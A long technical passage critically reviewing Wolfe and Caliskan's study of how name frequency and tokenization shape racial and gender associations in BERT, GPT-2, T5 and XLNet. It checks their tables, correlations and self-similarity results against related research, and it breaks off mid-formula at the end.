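Two of Wolfe and Caliskan's statements about these medians don't match their table. They write that every group of men's names has a higher median than every group of women's names in OpenWebText, Wikipedia and C4. But in C4, Hispanic men's names are rarer than both white and Asian women's names, and in OpenWebText the lowest median for men's names is only 73 occurrences above the highest for women's. They also write that Asian, Black and Hispanic women's names have the lowest medians in every text. This is true of OpenWebText and Wikipedia, but not of C4, where Asian women's names are more common than Hispanic men's, as noted above. It is also not true of BooksCorpus,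 where Hispanic men's names are rarer than Black and Asian women's names, and Black women's names are more common than Asian men's.

### Which names stay whole

The next table gives the percentage of each group's names that each tokenizer keeps as a single token.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 21.8 | 25.0 | 19.9 | 30.8 |
| Black women | 8.1 | 54.1 | 2.7 | 16.2 |
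| Hispanic women | 12.2 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| White women | 30.8 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 26.2 |
| Asian men | 33.1 | 37.6 | 19.8 | 39.2 |
| Black men | 56.3 | 43.8 | 21.9 | 53.1 |
| Hispanic men | 32.9 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| White men | 61.9 | 53.5 | 32.8 | 59.0 |

BERT, T5 and XLNet keep white men's names whole most often, followed by Black men's names, the same order as for frequency. The percentages for Black names again represent very few names. Of the 37 Black women's names, BERT keeps three whole, T5 one and XLNet six. One more whole name would raise a model's percentage for this group by 2.7 points.

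The way BERT splits names may explain Lepori's finding that female words were closer to Black men's names than to Black women's. The BERT column shows that the model keeps 18 of the 32 Black men's names on Wolfe and Caliskan's list whole, but only three of the 37 Black women's names. Lepori used different names, so these counts don't prove that splitting caused his result, but they make that explanation much more plausible.

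Frequency does not explain every difference. White women's names have a higher median frequency than Asian women's names in all four texts, yet GPT-2, T5 and XLNet keep a larger share of the Asian women's names whole. Length may be the reason. In the voter records that An and Rudinger used, Asian first names average 4.4 letters, compared with 6.5 for Black names and 6.4 for Hispanic names. Short strings need fewer merges to become one token, and they are more likely to occur as a word or part of a word in other contexts.

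Wolfe and Caliskan state that BERT and XLNet keep white names whole more often than Asian, Black or Hispanic ones. For XLNet, this is true when men's and women's names are combined, with about 40 percent of white names and 36 percent of Asian names kept whole, but not for women's names alone.

### A doubtful figure for GPT-2

In the table, GPT-2 keeps 54.1 percent of Black women's names whole and 53.5 percent of white men's, although the paper's text states that white men's names rank first in every model. The figure for Black women's names represents 20 names; one fewer would have lowered it to 51.4 percent.

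The figure may also be a misprint. Two out of 37 is 5.41 percent, so a misplaced decimal point could have turned two names into 20. If so, the paper would be right that white men's names come first in every model and that most models keep less than 10 percent of Black and Hispanic women's names whole. The table as printed contradicts both statements.

The frequencies support this suspicion. The group's 37 names have a median of 1,034 occurrences in OpenWebText, so at most 18 of them can occur more often than that. If 20 names are whole, at least two of them occur 1,034 times or fewer. Yet GPT-2 splits more than half of the Black men's names, although half of those names occur more than 12,000 times.

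An and Rudinger's data also suggest an error in Wolfe and Caliskan's table, which lists three Black women's names kept whole by BERT's tokenizer and 20 by GPT-2's. An and Rudinger wanted 30 such names from each group and found at least that many for Black women with BERT's tokenizer, but only 12 with GPT-2's. The two studies used different lists of names, and Wolfe's 2022 erratum does not mention the tokenization table, so a misprint is only a guess. But the GPT-2 figure is too doubtful to support any claim that GPT-2's tokenizer favors Black women's names.

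### How closely splitting follows frequency

Wolfe and Caliskan used Spearman's rho to measure how closely a name's frequency is related to whether it stays whole. The correlation is highest in BERT (.835), followed by XLNet (.792), GPT-2 (.772) and T5 (.630). These values understate the relationship. A name is either whole or split, so all whole names tie in rank, and so do all split names. With that many ties, rho can't reach 1 even if every whole name is more common than every split one.

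Let p be the share of names that stay whole. Let q be the probability that a whole name is more common than a split one, if one of each is drawn at random. For a long list with few ties in frequency,

rho = (2q − 1) √(3p(1 − p)).

The square root is the highest value that rho can reach, when q is 1. The group sizes and percentages above give p for each model, assuming that Wolfe and Caliskan coded each name simply as whole or split:

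| | Names kept whole (p) | Reported rho | Highest possible rho | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40% | .835 | .85 | 99% |
| GPT-2 | 33% | .772 | .81 | 97% |
| T5 | 19% | .630 | .69 | 96% |
| XLNet | 38% | .792 | .84 | 97% |

Frequency thus nearly determines which names stay whole in all four models. T5's correlation looks much weaker than BERT's mainly because T5 keeps so few names whole. The differences between groups in BERT must come largely from how common their names are. Other causes may also contribute, especially for names of middling frequency. In current tokenizers, for example, Nayeem and Rafiei still find differences between groups after adjusting for frequency and length.

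Wolfe and Caliskan take the .792 for XLNet as a sign that Wikipedia and BooksCorpus are representative of all the text XLNet was trained on. This does not follow, because names that are common in one large collection of English text tend to be common in others, so almost any such collection would probably give a high correlation. T5's correlation is lower than XLNet's, even though its counts come from a reconstruction of its own training text.

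### The same name with and without a space

GPT-2's percentages also depend on whether the names were tokenized with a space in front of them, which the paper does not report. Before GPT-2's tokenizer merges any letters, it splits the text into words and keeps the space before each word as part of that word. Nancy at the start of a text and Nancy after a space are therefore different strings, and the vocabulary may contain one but not the other.

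Hugging Face's documentation for this tokenizer gives the example "Hello world", which becomes tokens 15496 and 995. With a space added at the start, it becomes 18435 and 995. The token for "world" stays the same because the word follows a space in both cases. "Hello" is a single token either way, but the added space changes its token number and therefore its initial embedding.

Rarer words can be whole or split depending on whether a space comes before them. In *LLM breakdown 1/6*, mikexcohen shows that GPT-2 keeps "banana" whole after a space but splits it without one. BART's tokenizer treats spaces the same way. In andrea's question *bart tokenizer tokenises same word differently*, it splits "Thames" into "Th" and "ames" at the start of a text but keeps the word whole later in a text.

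GPT-2 can split a name differently depending on whether a space comes before it, because of how byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary. Suppose Nancy occurs 950 times after a space and 50 times without one, for example at the start of a line or after a quotation mark. The letter pairs inside "ancy" occur in both forms, 1,000 times in all, so the tokenizer soon merges them. The last merge would join "ancy" to the N, a pair that occurs 950 times when the N has a space attached but only 50 times when it does not. If the vocabulary fills up before the tokenizer reaches pairs that occur 50 times, Nancy is one token after a space and "N" plus "ancy" without one. An and Rudinger report the split into "N" and "ancy" for GPT-2, so they evidently entered the name without a space.

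Wolfe and Caliskan write only that they used the "default" tokenizers. By default, GPT-2's tokenizer adds no space before the first word, so if they entered each name alone, their GPT-2 percentages describe names at the start of a text. GPT-2 keeps 33 percent of names whole, compared with 40 percent for BERT, although GPT-2's vocabulary is about two thirds larger. This weakly suggests that they did enter each name alone.

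In most sentences, including those in Wolfe and Caliskan's experiments, such as "I saw Latisha last week", a name follows a space. If their percentages are for names without a preceding space, they probably understate how often GPT-2 handles a name as one token in those sentences. The differences between groups could be larger or smaller than reported, depending on which names are single tokens only after a space.

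Other researchers can avoid the problem by tokenizing each name inside the sentence they plan to use, or by switching on an option that adds a space at the start of every text. *BPE tokenizers and spaces before words*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, explains that the option makes tokenization more intuitive but slightly lowers a model's performance, since the model was trained without the extra space. That drawback doesn't matter for counting whole names.

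The other three models largely avoid this problem. BERT's tokenizer separates words at spaces before splitting them, and SentencePiece, which XLNet and T5 use, adds a space at the start of a text by default. But the written form still matters in newer tokenizers. Nayeem and Rafiei count 13,575 whole names in the GPT-5 tokenizer if they accept any written form, and 6,769 if they accept only the form with an initial capital.

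### Country names in BERT

If frequency explains most of the splitting, other kinds of names should show the same pattern. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, examined the names of the 193 members of the United Nations in the same cased version of BERT. They estimated frequencies from Wikipedia and BooksCorpus:

| Tokens in the name | Countries | Average frequency | Average GDP, billions of dollars |
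|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 74,882 | 431 |
| 2 | 32 | 68,148 | 871 |
| 3 | 15 | 8,711 | 35 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 4,309 | 15 |

Uzbekistan is one token, Grenada is three and Eswatini is at least four. The second row doesn't follow the pattern for wealth because 34 countries have names with more than one word. "United States", for example, is two tokens no matter how often it occurs. BERT keeps 134 of the 159 one-word country names as single tokens.

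Zhou and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the number of tokens from the natural logarithm of the frequency:

tokens = 7.17 − .55 ln(frequency)

A country mentioned 75,000 times has a predicted name length of 1.0 tokens, and one mentioned 7,500 times has a predicted length of 2.3. Frequency explains 38 percent of the variation in the number of tokens, even when multi-word names are included. Frequency also has a correlation of .82 with a country's GDP. BERT's tokenizer tends to split the names of poorer countries into more pieces, even though it contains no information about wealth or race.

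The difference is larger for cities. Among one-word names of cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, BERT keeps 53 of 64 whole for the United Kingdom but only one of 89, Lagos, for Nigeria.

The country names also show how splitting can distort comparisons between vectors. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the pieces of split names, those names were more similar to one another (average cosine .668) than whole names were (.628). When they used only the first piece, split names were less similar to one another (.589) than whole names were (.625). Wolfe and Caliskan averaged the pieces in their association tests, so a group with many split names could look more uniform than it would under another method.

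Rare names differ from common ones even when the tokenizer keeps both whole. Zhou and colleagues compared the 134 whole country names and found that the rarest tenth were slightly more similar to one another than the most common tenth (.610 versus .582). Frequency explained only 8 percent of the variation in a country's average similarity to the others, and 9 percent when all the names appeared in identical sentences. Frequency affects similarity much less than it affects splitting, but a tokenizer that kept every name whole would not remove the effect on similarity.

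They also masked country names in Wikipedia sentences and had BERT predict them. BERT was right 42 percent of the time for the richest quarter of the countries and 26 percent for the poorest. It could not have predicted a name split into several tokens, because each mask stands for one token. To test whether more text would help, they trained BERT further on 1,000 sentences about each of 20 randomly chosen countries. Accuracy rose from 32 to 45 percent for those countries and fell from 32 to 29 percent for the others. The tokenizer, which splits the names, did not change, so the gain came from the added text.

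## Whether rarer names carry more negative associations

Non-white names and women's names tend to be rarer than white men's names in the models' training texts. If the models also associate rare names with unpleasant words, these groups' names are at a double disadvantage. Wolfe and Caliskan tested this by scoring each name's association with pleasant and unpleasant words and correlating the scores with the names' frequency. Among non-white names in BERT, the correlation between frequency and pleasantness was .492, meaning that BERT tends to associate the rarer names with less pleasant words. But the correlation disappears with a different list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and GPT-2 and XLNet show no similar correlation.

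### A score for a single name

The WEAT effect size compares two groups of names, so it gives no value for an individual name. Wolfe and Caliskan used a single-name version:

score(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B)

The numerator is the same as in WEAT. The denominator is the spread of this one name's cosine similarities across the attribute words, whereas WEAT uses the spread of scores across names.

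In the earlier invented example, Nancy's cosines were .30 and .26 with the pleasant words and .14 and .10 with the unpleasant ones, a gap of .16 between the means. The standard deviation of the four cosines is .0952, so Nancy's score is .16/.0952 = 1.68. Latisha's cosines were .22 and .18 with the pleasant words and .16 and .12 with the unpleasant ones. The gap is .06 and the standard deviation is .0416, so her score is .06/.0416 = 1.44.

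Dividing by the standard deviation can change the order of names. If Latisha's cosines were .20, .20, .14 and .14, the gap between the means would still be .06, but the name would score 1.73, above Nancy. The score reflects how cleanly a name's cosines separate the two lists, so a name with a small gap can still score high.

Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the sentence "This person's name is ..." and every attribute word into "This is ...". They used the vector of the name or word itself, averaging the vectors of its pieces if the tokenizer had split it. Because the name comes last, GPT-2 can use the rest of the sentence as context. However, Husse and Spitz found much lower scores for the same names when they switched from templates to Reddit comments, so one artificial sentence per name is a narrow basis for conclusions.

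### Choosing the layer with ValNorm

To find each model's semantic layer, Wolfe and Caliskan adapted a test of word vectors called ValNorm, which Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, had developed for older models with one vector per word. It works as follows:

1. Take 399 words that college students rated for pleasantness in a 1986 study.
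2. Score each word with the formula above, using 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant attribute words.
3. Compute Pearson's correlation between the scores and the ratings. Unlike Spearman's rho, it uses the values themselves and not their ranks.

On seven sets of older English word vectors, the correlation was between .82 and .88. Wolfe and Caliskan ran the test on every layer of the four models and kept the best layer from each. The correlations in those layers were just as high: .881 in layer 9 of BERT, .859 in layer 7 of GPT-2, .854 in layer 5 of XLNet and .892 in layer 12 of the T5 encoder.

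These figures show that the chosen layers represent the pleasantness of ordinary words well, but they may not do the same for names. Most of the 399 words are very pleasant or very unpleasant, so they are easy to sort. *VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) later ran a similar test with a much larger lexicon and separated words that the tokenizer keeps whole from words that it splits. In GPT-2, the correlation with human ratings reached .70 for whole words but never exceeded .46 for split ones. In XLNet, the figures were .72 and .45. The test did not control for word frequency, so rarity may account for some of the gap. Still, all four models split most of the 3,757 names, so most of the name scores come from split-word vectors, which represent pleasantness less accurately.

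### The correlations

The table gives Spearman's rho between a name's frequency and its score. The race tests cover only non-white names, and the gender tests only women's names. In the race tests, a positive number means more common names are closer to the pleasant words. In the gender tests, a negative number means more common names are more strongly associated with family or the arts, the stereotypical association for women.

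| | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: pleasantness, 25 words per list | .492 | −.011 | .020 | −.139 |
| Race: pleasantness, 8 words per list | −.021 | −.022 | .229 | .020 |
| Gender: career and family | −.553 | .065 | .063 | −.333 |
| Gender: mathematics and arts | −.311 | .139 | .094 | −.199 |
| Gender: science and arts | −.304 | .244 | −.080 | .164 |

BERT's headline correlation of .492 comes from the longer word lists. With the shorter lists, it is −.021. T5 shows no correlation on the longer lists and a modest one on the shorter. Wolfe and Caliskan state in a caption that infrequent non-white names are more negative in BERT and T5, but this holds only on the longer lists for BERT and only on the shorter lists for T5, and no model shows the pattern on both.

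The choice of word list had already affected BERT's results in Guo and Caliskan's tests, where its bias toward white names from the résumé experiment almost disappeared with the shorter list. Two lists meant to measure pleasantness should not produce such different results, and the paper does not explain why they do.

### Which names the .492 describes

Of the 920 non-white names, 432 are Hispanic, 419 are Asian and 69 are Black. The correlation therefore mostly describes Hispanic and Asian names, and it could be nearly as high even if frequency made no difference among the Black names.

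The correlation also does not compare non-white names with white ones. Wolfe and Caliskan do not report the same correlation for the 2,837 white names, which would have been an obvious control. If rare white names also score lower than common white names, the result applies to rare names in general, and it affects non-white names more only because more of them are rare. Pooling the groups is also a problem because men's names are more common than women's in every racial group. If BERT's vectors for men's names happen to be closer to the pleasant words, that alone would produce a positive correlation.

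The p-value in the paper is wrong for this number of names. The usual test statistic for a correlation of .492 among 920 names is

t = .492 × √(918 / (1 − .492²)) = 17.1,

which gives a p-value of roughly 10⁻⁵⁶. The paper has 10⁻¹⁶⁷, which would take about 2,750 names. (The p-value for career and family, 10⁻¹⁶¹, does fit the 2,003 women's names.) The correlation is significant either way. The discrepancy would matter only if Wolfe and Caliskan had computed the .492 itself from some other set of names. The 2022 erratum by Wolfe concerns a different measurement and does not mention these correlations.

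### Why frequency points the other way for gender

For women's names in BERT, all three correlations are negative, so more common names have more stereotypical associations. More common names therefore have more favorable associations in the longer race test but more stereotypical ones in the gender tests. The two findings also describe largely different names, since about 81 percent of the women's names are white.

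One explanation for the gender result is that BERT associates women's names more clearly with women when the names are common. Lepori found that BERT's vectors for Black women's names, many of them rare, barely reflect gender, as did Jiang and Fellbaum. If a name's vector contains little information about gender, there is no particular reason for it to be close to "family". More text about a name would then strengthen both the gender information and the stereotype.

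That account doesn't simply extend to race. If more text also made a name's racial association clearer, and BERT associated non-white groups with unpleasantness, the more common non-white names should score lower, but with the longer lists they score higher. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude from the two results that adding more text about under-represented groups may not be enough, because the contexts their names appear in also need to be fair and diverse.

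XLNet resembles BERT on the career/family and mathematics/arts tests, but not on the science/arts test. In GPT-2, the more common women's names are slightly less stereotyped on all three tests. Within BERT, the gender result is more consistent than the race result, but it does not hold across all four models.

### How frequency distorts cosine similarity

Word frequency affects cosine similarity, which can also produce a correlation between frequency and an association score. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) took BERT's vectors for 500 words in ten sentences each and measured the smallest sphere containing each word's ten vectors. More frequent words tended to have larger spheres (r = .63).

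They then used cosine similarity to predict how similar people would find two words on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction was 5.8 for "alcohol" and "chemistry", whose vectors occupy some of the smallest spheres, but people rated the pair 3.6. The prediction was .76 for "eliminate" and "out", which have some of the largest spheres, but people rated the pair 4.4. Cosine similarity tends to overstate the similarity of words whose vectors are close together and understate that of words whose vectors are spread out. The size of the error had a correlation of up to .42 with sphere size, but only .10 to .20 with frequency.

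Differences in meaning do not explain the effect. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's vectors for the same word in two sentences. Cosine similarity fell as frequency rose, even among pairs in which the word had the same meaning and after they controlled for the number of meanings the word can have. For the most common tenth of the words, human judges found the same meaning in 54 percent of pairs, while a cutoff based on cosine similarity classified 25 percent as having the same meaning.

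This distortion does not necessarily change the name scores. If all four of Nancy's cosines fell by .05, neither the standard deviation nor the gap between the means would change, so Nancy would still score 1.68. Halving all four cosines would also leave the score unchanged. The distortion can create a correlation between score and frequency only if it affects pleasant and unpleasant words differently, and more so for rare names than for common ones.

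### Evidence from older word vectors

Rarer names do seem to carry more negative associations in older word vectors. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained separate vectors on tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and ran WEAT with white and Black names on each. The scores correlated with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation, including people's results on the Implicit Association Test (.23), but three correlations had the wrong sign. For example, scores were less anti-Black in areas with more racial resentment. None of the five correlations was significant after van Loon and colleagues controlled for how common Black names were relative to white ones in each area's tweets.

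They explain that the vectors of frequent words tend to be near those of positive words, and the vectors of rare words near those of negative ones, so a group's names can look negative just because they are rare. They cite Wolfe and Caliskan's correlation as consistent with this but leave tests on BERT to future work.

Their explanation assumes that positive words are more common than negative ones. *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (2011) supports this for web text in three languages. But Dodds and colleagues, in a study reprinted in *Towards a science of human stories* (2017), had people rate 100,000 words in ten languages and found that the general bias towards positive words hardly depends on how often the words occur. For the name scores, the assumption only needs to hold for the 50 attribute words, which could be checked by counting how often they occur in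 BERT's training text.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) give the clearest proof that frequency alone can create associations, in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. They shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which removed every real association but kept each word's frequency the same. In three kinds of word vectors trained on the shuffled text, frequent words were still more similar to one another than other words were. In another test, they deleted most of the sentences containing "he" from the original text. When few enough were left, the GloVe vectors for "war" and "battle" leaned further towards "she" than the vector for "hostess" did.

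There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to BERT. First, frequent words come out too similar to one another in the older vectors, whereas cosine similarity understates their similarity in BERT. If pleasant words are the more common ones, BERT's distortion should, if anything, make common names look less pleasant, which is the opposite of the .492 correlation. Second, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini and Fernandez Slezak, 2023) found that frequent words tend to look male in shuffled text, but common women's names in BERT lean towards the female stereotype.

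### Split names and split attribute words

The measure could more plausibly affect BERT's scores through tokenization, because BERT splits nearly all the rarer names and may split more words on one attribute list than on the other. Garí Soler and colleagues found that BERT's vectors for ordinary nouns and verbs are most similar when both words are split, whatever the words mean. If the same is true of names, a split name would score as more similar to whichever list contains more split words.

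Suppose a split name's cosine is .05 higher with split words than with whole ones, and BERT splits five of the 25 unpleasant words but only one of the 25 pleasant ones. The name's mean cosine then rises by .010 with the unpleasant words and by .002 with the pleasant ones. If the standard deviation is .04, the name's score drops by about .2. The same would happen to every split name. Because split names are the rarer ones, this would produce a correlation between rarity and unpleasantness that has nothing to do with what the names mean.

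The numbers are invented, but the problem seems real, since BERT's preference for white names reversed when Husse and Spitz kept only attribute words that BERT does not split. Wolfe and Caliskan also recognized the risk in their 2022 study and removed split words from both lists before comparing whole words with split ones, but they had not done this for the names.

Splitting is unlikely to account for all of the .492 correlation. BERT keeps about 27 percent of the 920 non-white names whole. If only being whole or split mattered, whole names would have to outscore split ones in about 92 percent of pairs to produce a correlation that high. But names in four pieces may differ from names in two, so splitting could explain more. The paper does not report a separate correlation for whole names, which would show how much remains without splitting.

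### The near-zero results in GPT-2 and XLNet

The near-zero race correlations in GPT-2 are weak evidence that frequency makes no difference in that model. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that when GPT-2 splits a word into pieces, the last piece reflects pleasantness better than the average of the pieces. The name scores use the average. They also found that a few unusually large entries dominate GPT-2's vectors in the top layer. Removing the directions these entries create raised the correlation with human ratings from .32 to .76 and made eight of ten WEAT results more stereotypical, though some results for names varied with the number of directions removed. The large entries should matter less in layer 7, where the correlation for ordinary words was already .859, so averaging the pieces is more likely to have distorted the name scores.

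In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) give the model a prompt such as "These words are associated: Latisha and" and record how likely each attribute word is to come next. They then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. If "love" gets .40, "peace" .30, "murder" .20 and "filth" .10, the pleasant words average .35 and the unpleasant ones .15, so Latisha scores the difference, .20. This method doesn't require averaging vectors or computing cosine similarity, and a split name needs no special treatment because it is part of the prompt.

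In GPT-2, this method found the expected association in all ten of the original WEAT tests, including those with white and Black names. Its scores for the 399 rated words also matched human ratings slightly better than the earlier cosine scores did (.79 compared with .76). Hodel and colleagues chose their prompts partly by testing them on GPT-2, which may have inflated these results. Even so, applying the method to Wolfe and Caliskan's list of names could show whether their near-zero correlations for GPT-2 come from the model or from how they measured it.

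## Similarity across contexts and the withdrawn overfitting result

Wolfe and Caliskan measured how much a name's vector changes when the name appears in different sentences. In all four models, the vectors of rarer names changed less. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the rare names too closely from the few training sentences that contained them and could not adapt the names' vectors to new sentences. The evidence for this explanation came from a programming error, which Wolfe reported in an erratum on November 29, 2022.

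### From stable vectors to overfitting

If a name's vector hardly changes between sentences, the model is using little information from the words around the name. The model may have underfitted the name, so that its layers barely change the initial embedding, or overfitted it, so that its layers change the embedding a great deal but produce nearly the same vector in every sentence.

Suppose a name's initial embedding is (1, 0). Its contextual embeddings in two sentences might be:

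| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to context | (.8, .6) | (.8, −.6) |
| Underfitted | (1, .1) | (1, −.1) |
| Overfitted | (.1, 1) | (−.1, 1) |

Whether a model underfits or overfits a name, the name's vector barely changes between sentences. Only comparing the vector with the name's initial embedding can distinguish the two cases. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore used self-similarity to measure how little the vector changes between sentences and linear CKA to measure how close it stays to the initial embedding.

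### How self-similarity works

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, introduced self-similarity to study BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. It is the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences, all from the same layer:

s(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here n is the number of sentences and wᵢ is the word's vector in sentence i. If Nancy appears in three sentences and the three pairs of vectors have cosines of .80, .75 and .70, its self-similarity is .75. A word whose vector is the same in every sentence scores 1.

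Ethayarajh used sentences that people had written, and found that "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest scores. These words have few meanings, so he concluded that a word's vector varies mostly because the word occurs in varied contexts. That would be a problem for a study of names, because common names probably occur in more varied sentences than rare ones. Wolfe and Caliskan avoided this problem by taking 1,000 Reddit sentences that contained "Taylor" and replacing "Taylor" with each of their 3,757 names, so that every name appeared in the same sentences. Taylor was a sensible choice because almost equal numbers of girls and boys had the name in the 1990 birth records. If the tokenizer split a name, they joined the vectors of its pieces end to end.

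A self-similarity score means little without a baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word that scores .95 in a layer where two random words have an average cosine of .99, so the word's own vectors are further apart than those of unrelated words. GPT-2 is close to this example, since random words have an average cosine of about .6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. He therefore subtracts the average for random words in the same layer from each score. After this correction, self-similarity falls from the lower layers to the upper ones in all three models, and it is close to zero in GPT-2's last layer.

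Wolfe and Caliskan's formula has no such correction. The omission does not affect their correlations with frequency, because subtracting the same number from every name's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does make comparisons of their averages across layers misleading.

### The results for names

The table gives Spearman's rho between a name's frequency and its self-similarity. A negative number means that rarer names have more stable vectors.

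| | First layer | Second layer | Semantic layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −.688 | −.683 | −.693 | −.598 |
| GPT-2 | −.703 | −.681 | −.633 | −.640 |
| T5 | −.523 | −.574 | −.573 | −.573 |
| XLNet | −.763 | −.732 | −.698 | −.649 |

(T5's semantic layer is its last layer, so its last two figures repeat one measurement.)

These are the most consistent results in the paper. All the correlations here are strong and have the same sign, although the models differ in design, training text and tokenizer. The correlations between frequency and pleasantness changed with the word list and mostly appeared in BERT alone.

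The next table gives the average self-similarity, with whole names first and split names second:

| | First layer | Second layer | Semantic layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .901 / .923 | .863 / .926 | .772 / .840 | .771 / .808 |
| GPT-2 | .761 / .855 | .762 / .815 | .736 / .826 | .810 / .974 |
| T5 | .933 / .974 | .916 / .965 | .702 / .769 | .702 / .769 |
| XLNet | .848 / .915 | .759 / .846 | .613 / .653 | .863 / .926 |

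Split names have higher average similarity throughout. Vectors for unrelated words also become more alike in the upper layers, so the rise in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet probably reflects the missing baseline and doesn't show that context affects names less there.

Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that models contextualize the names of majority groups more than those of minority groups. They report no averages by race or gender, so this conclusion depends on how name frequency varies by group. Black men's names, however, are the second most common group in all four training texts, so their vectors should respond to context more than those of white women's names. The conclusion is more plausible for Black and Hispanic women's names, most of which are rare and split into subwords.

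### Ordinary words show the same pattern

Frequency has a similar effect on words in general. Zhou and colleagues confirmed in 2022, using 39,621 words, that the sphere enclosing BERT's vectors for a word is larger for more common words. The sphere's radius had a correlation of .62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Common words also tend to have more meanings, which could explain why their vectors are more spread out. In a smaller set of about 1,250 words, frequency alone explained 48 percent of the variation in radius, and the number of meanings alone explained 45 percent. Together they explained 58 percent, so frequency accounts for some variation that the number of meanings does not.

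Zhou and colleagues took each word from its own natural sentences, so the pattern they found may have arisen because common words appeared in more varied sentences. The names showed the same pattern even though they all appeared in the same sentences, which rules out this explanation for them. The result for ordinary words also suggests that the pattern has little to do with names as such.

It is also unclear whether a stable vector is a disadvantage. In a 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which word a BERT vector belonged to. It made more errors on common words, probably because their vectors are more spread out. The classifier misidentified 34 percent of words with more than ten meanings, compared with 4 percent of words with only one. By this measure, a rare word's stable vectors make it easier to recognize. That might help a model keep track of who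 Latisha is across several sentences, though the model would also need to record the information about her in each sentence.

### Pieces of a name as context for each other

Splitting a name into tokens can raise its self-similarity even if the model handles rare and common names equally well. In "I saw Latisha last week", the vector for "tisha" depends on the tokens around it, including "La", which is the same in all 1,000 sentences. Nancy isn't split, so all of its context changes from one sentence to the next.

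A simplified layer shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each new vector is a mixture of the token's old vector, with a weight of .5, and vectors from its context, which share the other .5. For Nancy, the whole .5 comes from the sentence. For "tisha", .2 comes from "La" and .3 from the sentence. If all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then:

- Nancy's vectors in two sentences have a cosine of .5² / (.5² + .5²) = .50.
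- The vectors for "tisha" have a cosine of (.5² + .2²) / (.5² + .2² + .3²) = .76.

The layer treats both tokens in the same way, yet "tisha" looks much less sensitive to context.

GPT-2's last layer poses a further problem because each vector there is used to predict the next token. The token after "Nancy" varies by sentence, from "last" in one to a comma in another, while the "La" in "Latisha" is always followed by "tisha". This may be why the gap between whole names (.810) and split names (.974) is largest in that layer.

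The prediction of fixed pieces is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When the pieces' vectors have equal length, the score for a two-piece name is the average of its pieces' scores. Even if "La" scored a perfect 1, "tisha" would need about .95 to bring the average to .974, and the model has to predict the rest of the sentence from "tisha" just as it does from Nancy. Fixed pieces could account for the gap only if the first pieces had much longer vectors, or if most names had many more than two pieces.

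The published figures also show that a simple division into whole and split names cannot account for most of the correlations with frequency. Suppose frequency affected self-similarity only by determining whether a name stays whole. The correlation between frequency and self-similarity would then be the product of two others: the one between frequency and staying whole, and the one between staying whole and self-similarity. For BERT, the former is .835. The latter can't exceed .85 in size because of the many ties. The product is therefore at most .71. The same calculation for all four models gives these limits:

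| | Strongest correlation from whole or split alone | Reported correlations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −.71 | −.598 to −.693 |
| GPT-2 | −.63 | −.633 to −.703 |
| T5 | −.43 | −.523 to −.574 |
| XLNet | −.66 | −.649 to −.763 |

T5 exceeds its limit in every layer, XLNet in three of four, and GPT-2 clearly in two. The division could explain the whole correlation only in BERT, so something else must also connect frequency with self-similarity in the other models. It could be frequency itself or the number of pieces, since a name in four pieces has more unchanging context than a name in two. A correlation for whole names alone would settle much of this. BERT keeps about 1,500 of the names whole, more than enough to calculate one, but Wolfe and Caliskan do not report it.

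### A few entries that dominate the upper layers

Cosine similarity is also a less reliable measure in the upper layers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few of the 768 entries in each vector largely determine the similarity score in those layers. In XLNet's last layer, one entry averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of .77.

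They removed the most influential entries and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. In the last layer, the cosines left after removing one entry explained 3 percent of the original variation in XLNet, 21 percent in BERT and 82 percent in GPT-2. Removing three entries lowered the GPT-2 figure to 23 percent. These entries strongly reflect a word's position in the text and nearby punctuation, and other entries matter more for the models' predictions.

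Self-similarity in the last layer may therefore reflect mainly how a few entries change with position and punctuation. The earlier layers don't have this problem, and in GPT-2 and XLNet the correlation with frequency is strongest in the first layer, so the main finding does not depend on the distorted layers. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each entry by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no entry can dominate. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on names with standardized entries.

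### What linear CKA compares

For the second step of the argument, Wolfe and Caliskan used linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers within a neural network or between networks. It needs two matrices, X and Y, which contain the two layers' vectors for the same examples. Each row is an example and each column is one entry of the vectors. After subtracting each column's average, one computes

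CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

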